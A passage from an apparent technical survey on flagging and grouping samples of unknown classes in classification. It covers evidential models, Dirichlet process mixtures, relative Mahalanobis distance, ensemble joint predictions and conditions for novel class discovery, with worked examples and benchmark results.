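Computing $C_k$ requires several predictions for every sample. An *evidential model* is a single network that predicts a whole distribution over the possible class probabilities. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced the approach, using a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class:

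$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. The total $\alpha_0$ determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around that average. In the usual version, the network outputs non-negative *evidence* $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The usual flag score is $K/\alpha_0$, which equals 1 when there is no evidence.

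With two classes, evidence of (50, 50) and evidence of (0, 0) both give each class an average probability of one half. A softmax output would be the same for both, but the flag score is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Wang, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Coarse-to-Fine Example Selection For Open-Set Annotation*, illustrate this with a cat, which is a known class, and a lynx, which is not. The cat has logits of (1.3, 2.3, 1.3) and the lynx has (0.7, 1.6, 0.53), so softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.57 for both. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The $\alpha_k$ sum to 17.3 for the cat and 8.7 for the lynx, so the lynx has about half as much evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and a lynx with larger logits would be missed.

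A Dirichlet distribution also provides a variance for each class, and substituting it into the definition of $C_k$ gives

$$C_k = \frac{1 - \mu_k}{2(\alpha_0 + 1)}.$$

The least probable class always has the largest share. For a jackal with average probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and $\alpha_0 = 9$, the shares are 0.020, 0.035 and 0.045. They add up to 0.1, as before, but "cat" now has the largest share, even though the two models in the earlier example agreed completely about "cat". Toure and Stephens object more generally that a Dirichlet's mean and total determine all its variances and covariances, so it cannot represent different patterns of disagreement. The vector would still separate this jackal from the fox, because their average probabilities differ.

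### Confusion and ignorance

A sample can be uncertain because it fits several known classes or because it fits none. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, proposed an early way of measuring the two separately. They call uncertainty among known classes *confusion* and the lack of support for any of them *ignorance*. Their network gives every class its own *plausibility* $pl_k$ between 0 and 1, and these do not have to sum to one. The following formulas then divide a total of one:

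$$\text{belief}_k = pl_k \prod_{j \neq k} (1 - pl_j), \qquad \text{ignorance} = \prod_{j=1}^{K} (1 - pl_j)$$

$$\text{confusion} = 1 - \text{ignorance} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{belief}_k$$

With two classes, plausibilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a belief of 0.09 in each class, confusion of 0.81 and ignorance of 0.01. Plausibilities of 0.1 and 0.1 give the same beliefs, but confusion is 0.01 and ignorance is 0.81. The total uncertainty is 0.82 in both cases.

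Confusion splits further into an amount for every combination of known classes. If dog and wolf each have a plausibility of 0.9 and cat has 0.1, the amount for dog and wolf is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.73$. A fox with high plausibilities for only dog and cat would instead have a large amount for that pair.

Fan and colleagues tested whether confusion was high between the predicted class and the correct one on images that the network had misclassified. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.895, against 0.604 for an ordinary evidential model and 0.709 for the best other method. To test ignorance, they mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from other datasets and scored all the added images as one extra class. The F1 score, which balances missed samples against false alarms, averaged 80.5 over the eleven classes with added images of scenes and 76.8 with added images from ImageNet, compared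 with 75.1 and 75.7 for the best earlier method. So the split separates two reasons for uncertainty, and ignorance is useful for flagging unknown images, but the experiments did not test whether the method can tell unknown classes apart.

### What later work found about evidential models

The name "evidence" suggests that $\alpha_0$ grows with the amount of relevant training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that this is not so for several widely used training objectives. On known samples, the ideal solution of these objectives is

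$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \nu\, p(k \mid x),$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of the class and $\nu$ is a constant that the designer sets before training. The total is therefore $K + \nu$ whether there are a hundred labelled samples or a million. In their experiments, epistemic uncertainty on known images stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The measured aleatoric uncertainty also changed with $\nu$, although it should depend only on the data.

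Flagging depends on $\alpha_0$ for unknown samples, which the formula doesn't cover. Some objectives add outliers during training and push their evidence down. Without such samples, a network that outputs $\alpha_k$ directly can give any value far from the training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential models are best understood as energy-based detectors. The connection is exact when $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, because $\log \alpha_0$ is then the energy score of the previous section with its sign reversed. On CIFAR-10, larger values of $\nu$ always improved detection. This fits their interpretation, since increasing $\nu$ widens the gap between known samples and the rest.

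Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, where they compare evidential uncertainty with the variation that would come from training on new datasets. They find that the uncertainty values are meaningful only relative to one another. This matters less for flagging than for other uses, because flagging with a threshold only requires the values to rank inputs correctly.

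Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, further narrowed the difference between evidential and ordinary classifiers. The logits fully determine the Dirichlet parameters, and an ordinary softmax classifier is the special case $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. They proved that the evidential training loss approaches an ordinary loss as evidence grows, with a gap proportional to $1/(\alpha_0 + 1)$. On a dataset of spoken commands, the simpler losses gave similar accuracy to the evidential loss and worked about as well for choosing which predictions to withhold.

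Practical results are mixed. *ANEDL* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) learns from an unlabelled pool that contains unknown classes and flags them with an evidential output. It keeps a separate softmax output for the known classes because the evidential one classifies them less accurately. In *probly*, the original evidential method also did badly at choosing which CIFAR-10 images people should label next, scoring 0.62 against 0.79 for random choice. Shen and colleagues had more success training a single evidential network to imitate a collection of separately trained models. This restores a link between uncertainty and data, but it requires training the collection first.

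### Feature directions that the logits ignore

All of these vectors have the same limit, which comes from the final layer. Let $f$ be a sample's features, a vector of length $d$. The logits are $z = Wf + b$, where the matrix $W$ has one row for each of the $K$ known classes. If $v$ is a direction with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(f + v) + b = Wf + b.$$

Moving a sample along $v$ leaves every logit unchanged. At least $d - K$ independent directions have this property, so a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten known classes has at least 502 of them. Two unknown classes that differ only in those directions receive the same softmax probabilities, energy, evidence, plausibilities, confusion and ignorance, because all of these depend only on $Wf$.

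Height is such a direction in the running example. U1 and U2 differ by $v = (0, 12)$ and both have logits of (0, 0). With $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, U1, U2 and the point (0, 0) between K1 and K2 all have $\alpha = (1, 1)$. At U3, the evidence for K2 is about 66 million times as large as at the centre of K2.

One type of evidential model avoids the error at U3 by estimating the density of each known class in feature space and using it as evidence. With a thousand labelled samples per class, the evidence would be below 0.00001 at the centres of U1, U2 and U3. The model would flag all three, but the Dirichlet parameters would be (1.00, 1.00) for each, because evidence is close to zero far from the known classes in any direction. This model therefore flags unknown classes better than the logits but separates them less well, since the logits at least distinguish U3 from the other two.

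A vector of distances to the known centres keeps a little more information, because it separates U3 from U1 and U2. It cannot separate U1 from U2, because they are mirror images across the line through the known centres and so have the same distances to every point on it. With more known classes and dimensions, the distances determine a sample's projection onto the flat space that the known centres span and how far the sample is from that space, but not in which direction.

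An ensemble's outputs can depend on further directions, because each member has its own final layer. The two tilted models of the running example respond to height, but they swap predictions between U1 and U2, so $C$ is (0.20, 0.20) at both centres. With two known classes, the variances of $p_1$ and $p_2$ are always equal, so $C$ gives no information beyond the mean prediction and the sum of its entries. U1 and U2 differ only in which model made which prediction, and joint predictions for two samples can use this difference.

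The argument weakens as the number of known classes grows. A ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K has more logits than features, so the logits can in principle determine the features completely. Even so, feature directions that matter little for the known classes may have little influence on the logits. The argument also applies only to the final layer. If earlier layers have already given two unknown classes the same features, as with the dogs and cats in the previous section, no function of those features can separate them.

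### Unknown classes that resemble different known ones

The vector is most useful when each unknown class resembles a different known class or combination of classes. A sixth class in the running example, centred at (−9, 0), would be the mirror image of U3. Both would have an energy of −27 at their centres, but the logits would be (27, −27) for the new class and (−27, 27) for U3, so the vector would separate them easily. $C_k$ would not help here because both models are certain, which makes every share practically zero. It helps only when the models disagree, as in the jackal and fox example.

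Two unknown classes that resemble the same known classes will still merge. For example, a classifier might be unsure between dog and wolf for both a coyote and a jackal, and that pattern of uncertainty would not distinguish them.

The opposite error can also occur, because samples of one unknown class can resemble different known classes. The softmax output changes sharply from one side of U1 to the other, so about 62 per cent of its samples receive a probability above 0.95 for one of the known classes, half of them for K1 and half for K2. The same is true of U2. Clustering the softmax vectors would split each unknown class in half and group the left half of U1 with the left half of U2.

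## The probability of a new class, and of two samples sharing it

The scores described so far measure how poorly a sample fits the known classes, or how much several models disagree about it. Li and colleagues argued that deciding whether a sample is new also requires its probability under the new classes. There are no labelled samples of those classes, but a model can include assumptions about them, such as how far apart class centres usually lie and how wide a class usually is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a sample belongs to a new class. The same assumptions give the probability that two samples share a new class, which no score of a single sample can provide.

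### The Dirichlet process mixture

The standard model of this kind is the *Dirichlet process mixture*, a probabilistic clustering model that always assigns some probability to a cluster not yet seen. It combines a rule for how often new classes appear with a description of what samples in each class look like.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) states that after $n$ samples, the next one belongs to class $k$ with probability $N_k/(\alpha+n)$, where $N_k$ is the number of samples in that class. It belongs to a new class with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, which is never zero. The *concentration* $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the designer, and larger values produce more classes.

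The description of the samples has two parts. For a known class, $p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)$ is the density of $x$ given the labelled samples $\mathcal{D}_k$, averaged over the centres and shapes that those samples leave plausible. A new class has no samples yet, so its density $p(x)$ is an average over all the centres and shapes that the prior allows. As Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, explain, Bayes' rule multiplies the two ingredients:

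$$P(k \mid x) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k), \qquad P(\text{new} \mid x) \propto \alpha\, p(x)$$

In the running example, let K1 and K2 have 1,000 labelled samples each, and let $\alpha = 1$. Assume that every class has unit variance and that class centres follow a normal distribution around (0, 0) with variance 16 in each direction. A sample of a new class then has variance 16 + 1 = 17 in each direction. At the centre of U1, the calculation goes as follows:

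1. The squared distance to each known centre is 45, so each known class has density $e^{-22.5}/2\pi = 2.7 \times 10^{-11}$.
2. Multiplying by 1,000 samples and adding the two classes gives a weight of $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$.
3. The density under a new class is $e^{-36/34}/(2\pi \cdot 17) = 0.0032$, and multiplying by $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged.
4. The probability of a new class is $0.0032/(0.0032 + 5.4 \times 10^{-8})$, or 0.99998.

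| Point | Weight of K1 and K2 | Weight of a new class | Probability of a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of K2, (3, 0) | 159 | 0.0072 | 0.00005 |
| Between K1 and K2, (0, 0) | 3.5 | 0.0094 | 0.003 |
| Centre of U1, (0, 6) | $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0032 | 0.99998 |
| Centre of U2, (0, −6) | $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.0032 | 0.99998 |
| Centre of U3, (9, 0) | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.00086 | 0.997 |

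The model flags all three unknown classes and accepts the ambiguous point (0, 0), which the softmax scores did not separate from U1. A new class becomes the more probable explanation only beyond about 4.8 units to the right of K2's centre, so the model still assigns about a tenth of U3's samples to K2.

The probability of a new class is again the same at U1 and U2. For a single sample, "new" is one option covering every unseen class, so the model flags unknown samples but does not separate them into classes.

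### The relative Mahalanobis distance as an approximation

A simple, common flag score is close to this probability. The Mahalanobis distance of section two adds up squared deviations from the nearest known centre over all feature directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined why it often fails when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, unknown images were clearly further away in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, known and unknown images were about equally far away on average, but these directions contributed so much to the total that they hid the difference.

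Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class. With $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ for the mean and covariance of that background Gaussian, the *relative Mahalanobis distance* is

$$u_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k \left[(f-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k) - (f-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(f-\mu_0)\right].$$

Directions in which the known classes look alike contribute almost equally to both terms and cancel. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR task and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a genomics benchmark. The gain was largest for networks that had not been trained on the known classes. When a pre-trained language model represented requests to a digital assistant, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92, but both distances reached 0.98 after the model was fine-tuned on the known request types.

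Ren and colleagues interpreted the score as a ratio between the density under a known class and the density under the background. Linderman and colleagues connected it to the Dirichlet process mixture. They first rewrote the probability that $x$ belongs to some known class. With $\bar N$ for the average number of samples per known class, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{known} \mid x)}{P(\text{new} \mid x)} = \underbrace{\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{\bar N}\,\frac{p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)}{p(x)}}_{\tilde C(x)} - \log\frac{\alpha}{\bar N}.$$

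The first term, $\tilde C(x)$, is a score that depends on the sample, and the second is a threshold set by $\alpha$. They then proved that $\tilde C(x)$ is close to $-\tfrac12 u_{\text{rel}}(x)$ plus a constant, under these conditions:

- All classes have the same covariance and the same number of samples, and that number is large.
- Class centres follow a normal distribution.
- The spread of the whole dataset is much larger than the spread within a class, in every direction.

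Even then, the two can differ by up to $\log K$ plus a small error, because the mixture adds the evidence for all known classes while the relative distance uses only the best one. The gap matters when several classes fit almost equally well. Midway between K1 and K2, the gap is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The third condition fails in the running example. K1 and K2 differ only horizontally, so the background Gaussian has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and each class also has vertical variance 1. Height therefore cancels out of $u_{\text{rel}}$. U1 gets a high score of 9, but so does the point (0, 0). An unknown class centred at (3, 6), directly above K2, would score −0.9, the same as K2's centre, so the relative distance would miss it, although the plain distance would flag it easily. Subtracting the background thus relies on unknown classes differing from the known ones in the same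 directions as the known classes differ from one another.

The same assumption enters the mixture if its prior is estimated from the known centres. Both centres have height zero, so a prior with their covariance would place every new class at height zero too, and the probability of a new class at U1 would fall from 0.99998 to 0.014. Using the covariance of all the labelled samples instead gives 0.99. Linderman and colleagues used the covariance of the centres for CIFAR and that of all the labelled samples for ImageNet, where it worked better. The variance of 16 in the running example is an assumption that the two known classes alone could not justify.

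### Benchmark results

Linderman and colleagues tested the mixture on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for flagging. They compared a version in which all classes share one covariance to hierarchical versions, in which each class has its own covariance but the prior pulls it towards the average. The "full" hierarchical version allows any covariance. The "coupled diagonal" version ignores correlations between features but lets all the variances of a class grow or shrink together. The table gives AUROCs for "near" unknown images, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones, which do not.

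| Flag score | CIFAR-10 (near, far) | CIFAR-100 (near, far) | ImageNet-1K (near, far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.884, 0.918 | 0.803, 0.789 | 0.758, 0.863 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.854, 0.902 | 0.589, 0.693 | 0.790, 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898, 0.924 | 0.802, 0.830 | 0.800, 0.926 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 0.898, 0.924 | 0.802, 0.830 | 0.793, 0.927 |
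| Mixture, full covariance | 0.906, 0.935 | 0.792, 0.812 | 0.707, 0.863 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 0.883, 0.907 | 0.781, 0.793 | 0.810, 0.907 |

The mixture with a shared covariance matches the relative distance almost exactly, as the theory predicts. The more flexible versions give mixed results. The full version is best on CIFAR-10 but overfits on ImageNet, where each class needs a covariance matrix for 768 features. The coupled version is best on near ImageNet images, but its accuracy on the known classes is 76.5 per cent, against 80.4 for the shared covariance. For flagging alone, the mixture offers modest gains over the relative distance, which takes a few lines of code. Its larger advantage is that it also applies to several samples at once.

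### Two samples

Suppose that a first sample at (0, 6) has started a new class. Before this sample, the model's best guess for the centre of a new class was (0, 0), with a variance of 16. For this particular class, the guess is now (0, 5.65), with a variance of 0.94. A second sample $x'$ can join the class, with weight $p(x' \mid x)$, or start another class, with weight $\alpha\, p(x')$. The ratio of the two densities is

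$$\Lambda(x, x') = \frac{p(x' \mid x)}{p(x')} = \frac{p(x, x' \mid \text{same new class})}{p(x)\,p(x')}$$

and with the variances of the running example it works out as

$$\Lambda(x,x') = 8.76\, \exp\!\left(-0.235\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + 0.0071\,\lVert x+x'\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term in the exponent penalises distance between the samples. The second slightly favours pairs far from the middle of the prior, because two separate classes are less likely to coincide there. Multiplying $\Lambda$ by the prior odds of $1/\alpha$ gives the odds that the two samples share a class.

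| First sample | Second sample | $\Lambda$ | Probability of the same class, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) in U1 | (0.5, 6) in U1 | 23 | 0.96 |
| (−1.5, 6) in U1 | (1.5, 6) in U1 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| (0, 6) in U1 | (0, −6) in U2 | $1.7 \times 10^{-14}$ | practically 0 |
| (0, 6) in U1 | (9, 0) in U3 | $2.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | practically 0 |

The probability of a new class is the same at U1 and U2, yet the model assigns samples from their centres to different classes with certainty. It also keeps the left and right halves of U1 together, whereas clustering the softmax vectors would have split them. If $\alpha$ is 1, the model puts about 97 per cent of pairs from U1 in the same class. Two samples with the same probability of being new can end up in separate groups because the model compares them with each other, not only with the known classes.

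The Dirichlet process gives a prior probability to every way of dividing any number of flagged samples into classes. For ten samples with $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that all share one class is 1 in 10, and that each has its own class is about 1 in 3.6 million. The features then raise or lower these probabilities.

The ratios become extreme when there are many features. In the running example, each coordinate adds 1.08 on average to the logarithm of $\Lambda$ for two samples of the same new class. With 768 such independent coordinates, $\Lambda$ would typically be around $e^{833}$. Real features are correlated, but the ratios still tend to be extreme, so probabilities from such a model are almost always close to 0 or 1, whether or not its assumptions hold. They are more useful for choosing the best option than for measuring confidence.

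### Groups that grow with each sample

*DP-BOA* applies these weights to a stream. It compares $N_k\,p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)$ for every existing class, known or recently started, with $\alpha\,p(x)$ for a new class. It assigns the sample to the class with the largest value and updates that class before the next sample arrives. The running example fixes each class's covariance in advance, whereas *DP-BOA* uses a prior over covariances, estimated from the known classes. This prior gives a new class a wide, heavy-tailed density that narrows as samples join. The prior for a new centre scales the within-class covariance by a single number in all directions. On the running example, this would give class centres a variance of about 9 both vertically and horizontally, which avoids the problem of known centres that lie on a line.

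The clearest evidence for grouping comes from removing parts of the method. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the full method reached 51.6 per cent accuracy on the unknown species, measured by matching groups one-to-one with true species. When classes were not updated with the samples assigned to them, this fell to 27.0 per cent, while accuracy on the known species fell only from 57.2 to 53.6 per cent. The method needs to update a new class with its first sample before comparing a second sample with it.

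Accuracy on unknown species was higher than with the best older method that uses no outside data, rising from 27.0 to 51.6 per cent on CUB, from 27.2 to 46.3 on a mollusc dataset and from 12.6 to 49.4 on an arachnid dataset. The gain was less than three points on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, accuracy was 75.8 per cent for known classes but 12.7 for unknown ones, lower than the 19.4 an older method reached. Each decision took at most 83 milliseconds. A compressed version reduced memory from over 600 to about 50 megabytes on the larger datasets and lowered accuracy by around one percentage point.

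*DP-BOA* sets $\alpha$ to $10^{-9}$, so a new class has almost no prior probability and depends almost entirely on its density. Varying $\alpha$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ moved overall accuracy by no more than about three points on each of three datasets. This is expected with 768 features, because a million-fold change in $\alpha$ shifts the log-odds by only about 14, and they can run into the hundreds. The assumed shape of a new class has a stronger effect. Changing how closely it must resemble the average known class in shape moved accuracy on unknown bird species from 53.2 to 40.7 per cent.

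Starting a class from a single sample also means that an outlier can become a class. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a system for finding new kinds of user request that requires more evidence. It fits a Dirichlet process mixture to compressed features and gives ambiguous samples partial membership of several clusters. A cluster becomes a new label only if it has enough samples, a high internal likelihood and sufficient reliability.

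### Joint predictions from several models

An ensemble can provide similar information without a model of the feature space. Its members usually contribute to an average prediction for each sample, called the *marginal* prediction. The *joint* prediction for two samples instead multiplies the predictions of each member before averaging over the members:

$$P(y, y' \mid x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)\, p_m(y' \mid x')$$

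The two tilted models of the running example show the difference. One gives K2 a probability of 0.95 for U1 and 0.05 for U2, and the other gives the reverse, so every marginal prediction is 0.5.

| Pair of samples | Both labels the same | Labels different |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the centre of U1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| One at the centre of U1, one at the centre of U2 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

From one model to the other, the predictions for two samples of U1 change in the same direction, while those for a sample of U1 and a sample of U2 change in opposite directions. This pattern separates the two classes even though every predicted label is wrong, since none of these samples belongs to K1 or K2. The mutual information between the two labels is 0.39 nats for both pairs, so it can't separate the classes, because it measures only the strength of the dependence and not its direction.

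This works because the two models happen to respond differently to height. An ensemble can separate unknown classes only along directions in which its members differ. These two models give the same predictions at height zero, so they cannot group U3, half of whose samples lie above the axis and half below. A further unknown class at (0, 12) would also move together with U1.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that many joint predictions are consistent with the same marginal ones. If a network gives each of two labels a probability of one half, the labels may be independent, as with coin tosses, or they may always agree. The paper uses this distinction to separate genuine ambiguity from a lack of data. Its networks take an extra random input, the *epistemic index*, which has the same role as the choice of ensemble member, so a single network can produce many different predictions.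 Adding this to a ResNet trained on ImageNet hardly changed the quality of its marginal predictions.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, tested popular Bayesian methods on data generated by random neural networks and found that some made accurate marginal predictions but poor joint predictions. The quality of the joint predictions determined how well a method did in later decisions. The tests covered only labels that the models were trained to predict, so the results may not extend to using joint predictions to group samples of unknown classes.

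Joint predictions for samples far from the known classes call for caution. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that the training loss of networks that make these predictions reduces disagreement only near the training data. Elsewhere, the joint prediction depends largely on a *prior function*, a frozen random network that receives the same epistemic index and whose output is added to that of the trained network. Whether the predictions for two distant samples vary together therefore depends mostly on how the designer built the frozen network. The prior function plays the same role as the variance of 16 in the mixture model, but it is harder to inspect.

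### Deciding a whole batch at once

Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, extended the comparison from pairs to an entire test batch. They argued that a threshold chosen from known classes is risky, because it uses no information about the unknown ones, and that clustering rejected samples afterwards may give a worse result than solving both problems together. Their method uses a *hierarchical Dirichlet process*, a model of several groups of data that can share clusters with one another. It works in four steps:

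1. The labelled samples of each known class form one group of data, and the whole test batch forms another.
2. The model describes each group as a mixture of Gaussian subclasses. It infers how many there are, and different groups can use the same subclass.
3. A sampling procedure repeatedly reassigns the samples to subclasses, given the current assignments of all the others. It runs for 30 iterations.
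4. A test sample takes the label of the known class that uses the same subclass. If no known class uses it, the sample is unknown.

The method has no explicit threshold on a score, but the settings of the prior have a similar effect. Geng and Chen chose these settings by treating half of the known classes as unknown during validation.

They compared the method with five earlier ones on images of digits, objects and faces and on measurements of printed letters. They scored each method by its F-measure over the known classes, which falls when the method accepts unknown samples but does not depend on how it groups them. With ten known letters, the method was about level with the best competitors when there were fewer than about six unknown letters, and clearly ahead with more. It also led on handwritten digits recorded with a pen and on objects. On faces, it led only slightly, and only with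 many unknown people. On scanned postal digits, a nearest-neighbour method did better when there were more than about three unknown digits.

Geng and Chen's method divided the digits too finely. On the postal data, where 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 were known and the other five digits were unknown, it put 45 per cent of the test samples into 14 new subclasses, almost three per unknown digit. On the pen-recorded data, it created 32 new subclasses for five unknown digits. It also split known digits, spreading the postal 3s over seven subclasses, but these can be merged again using their labels. The method has no way to merge the subclasses of an unknown digit. Geng and Chen acknowledge that their new classes exist only at the level of subclasses, and they do not report whether each new subclass contains a single digit.

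The other drawback is computation, because the method repeats the whole clustering, including the training data, whenever a new batch arrives. The time grows with the cube of the number of features and with the product of iterations, subclasses and groups, so the researchers first reduced images to between 39 and 69 features. Varying the batch size from a fifth of the test set to all of it hardly affected the F-measure, but the comparison does not cover batches of only a few samples, which would give the method less to compare. The method uses the training labels only to assign samples to groups, so it also gives up information that an ordinary classifier would use to separate known classes.

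### Testing the Gaussian assumption

All the mixture calculations in this section assume that each class is Gaussian, and the simplest also assume that all classes have the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both assumptions on networks trained to classify ImageNet. If the features were Gaussian, the lengths of the feature vectors within a class would barely vary. In a SwinV2 transformer, they varied widely both within and between classes, and deviations from the class centres had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The variances of individual classes also differed considerably from the shared covariance. A vision transformer trained with a particular recipe of regularisation and image augmentation fitted both assumptions quite well. Its score for the mismatch in variances was 0.05, against 0.26 for SwinV2.

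These violations affect flagging. Images with short feature vectors receive small Mahalanobis distances whether they are known or not, so a plain black picture can pass as known. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. They measured the share of unknown images that a method accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of known ones. Averaged over 44 networks, this share fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent for the plain distance and from 41.8 to 38.9 per cent for the relative one. The plain distance improved in 41 networks, and two of the three exceptions came from the training recipe whose features were already close to Gaussian.

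Dividing by length can also remove useful information. In the running example, it would move the centres of K2 and U3 to the same point, (1, 0), and no later step could separate them. The improvement on ImageNet suggests that length carries little information about class membership in those networks, but this may not hold for every set of unknown classes.

Linderman and colleagues found further evidence against a shared covariance. Among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the covariances differed far more than chance would explain, and a class with a large variance in one direction tended to have large variances in the others too. Classes differ in overall width, and this matters more for grouping than for flagging. Suppose U1 had a variance of 4 instead of 1, while the model still assumed 1. A sample at its centre would be just as easy to flag, but the model would split about 42 per cent of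 pairs from U1 into different classes, up from 3 per cent.

A prior that allows each class its own covariance reduces this problem. When *DP-BOA* replaced its flexible covariances with spherical ones, accuracy on unknown bird species fell from 51.6 to 36.1 per cent. However, estimating a flexible covariance still requires enough samples, and an unknown class starts with only one sample.

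## When unknown classes can be told apart at all

The mixture model groups two samples when they lie close together in feature space. This works only if distance reflects the differences that define a class, but objects usually differ in several ways at once.

### One pool, several valid groupings

*Meta Discovery* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a few cards that a person could sort by colour, shape or frame. Nothing in the cards favours one rule over the others, so, as with the car photographs, only the known classes indicate which rule is meant.

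*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces a dataset called Clevr-4 to test whether methods use this clue. Each image is a computer-generated scene of one to ten objects. The objects' shape, colour, texture and number are chosen independently, with ten options for each, so there are four equally valid ways to group the same images into ten classes.

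The researchers first ignored the known classes and ran *k-means*, which groups samples into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, on the features of ten pretrained networks. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for three of the networks. Random grouping would score about 10%.

| Network | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
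| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 78.7 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 13.5 | 64.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |

DINOv2 groups images by shape almost perfectly but is close to chance on the other three groupings. A better network would not solve this, because a single grouping cannot match four independent ones. The learner needs information about which grouping is wanted, and it must assume that unknown classes differ from one another in the same kind of way as known classes do.

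### Conditions under which discovery is solvable

Chi and colleagues turned this assumption into a theorem about novel class discovery, where every sample in the unlabelled pool belongs to an unknown class. Let $X^l$ be a random sample from the known classes and $X^u$ one from the unknown classes, and let $f^l$ and $f^u$ be the functions that assign them to their true classes. If $R_i$ is the region in which class $i$ occurs, the overlap between classes is

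$$\tau(X, f(X)) = \max_{i \neq j} P(R_i \cap R_j).$$

A transformation $\pi$ turns the raw input into a much shorter feature vector. It preserves the classes if the overlap is no larger after the transformation than before. Let $\Pi^l$ be the set of transformations that preserve the known classes and $\Pi^u$ the set that preserve the unknown ones. The theorem has four conditions:

- **A.** Known and unknown samples occupy separate regions and have no class in common.
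- **B.** The classes are separable to some degree: the overlaps $\epsilon^l$ and $\epsilon^u$ are both below 1.
- **C.** Neither $\Pi^l$ nor $\Pi^u$ is empty.
- **D.** At least one transformation preserves both sets of classes: $\Pi^l \cap \Pi^u \neq \emptyset$.

The learner looks for the transformation $\hat\pi$ that minimises the sum of the two overlaps,

$$J(\pi) = \tau(\pi(X^l), f^l(X^l)) + \tau(\pi(X^u), f^u(X^u)).$$

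Under all four conditions, $\hat\pi$ keeps the overlap of the unknown classes at $\epsilon^u$. No transformation can reduce an overlap, because samples that coincide before it also coincide afterwards. A transformation that satisfies D therefore makes both terms of the sum as small as possible, so every other minimiser of the sum must do the same. If $\epsilon^u = 0$, a clustering algorithm can in principle separate the unknown classes perfectly.

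In the running example, suppose each class is cut off at its circle of radius 3, so that no classes overlap, and the learner may keep only one of the two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate separates K1 from K2 but merges U1 and U2. If the three unknown classes are equally common, their overlap is 2/3 and $J = 0 + 2/3$. The vertical coordinate separates all three unknown classes but merges the known ones, so $J = 1 + 0$. Without D, the learner therefore keeps the horizontal coordinate, which has the lower $J$, and can no longer tell U1 from U2. Chi and colleagues prove more generally that if the known classes are at least as separable as the unknown ones, and merging known classes always adds more to the sum than merging unknown ones, then without D the transformation that minimizes the sum makes the unknown classes overlap more than they need to.

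They argue that D is plausible when known and unknown samples come from the same collecting process. For example, a botanist who gathers familiar plants in a forest will also pick up some unfamiliar ones, and all of them have leaves, stems and roots. D is less plausible when experts label part of an arbitrary collection, where the known classes may be animals and the unknown ones cars.

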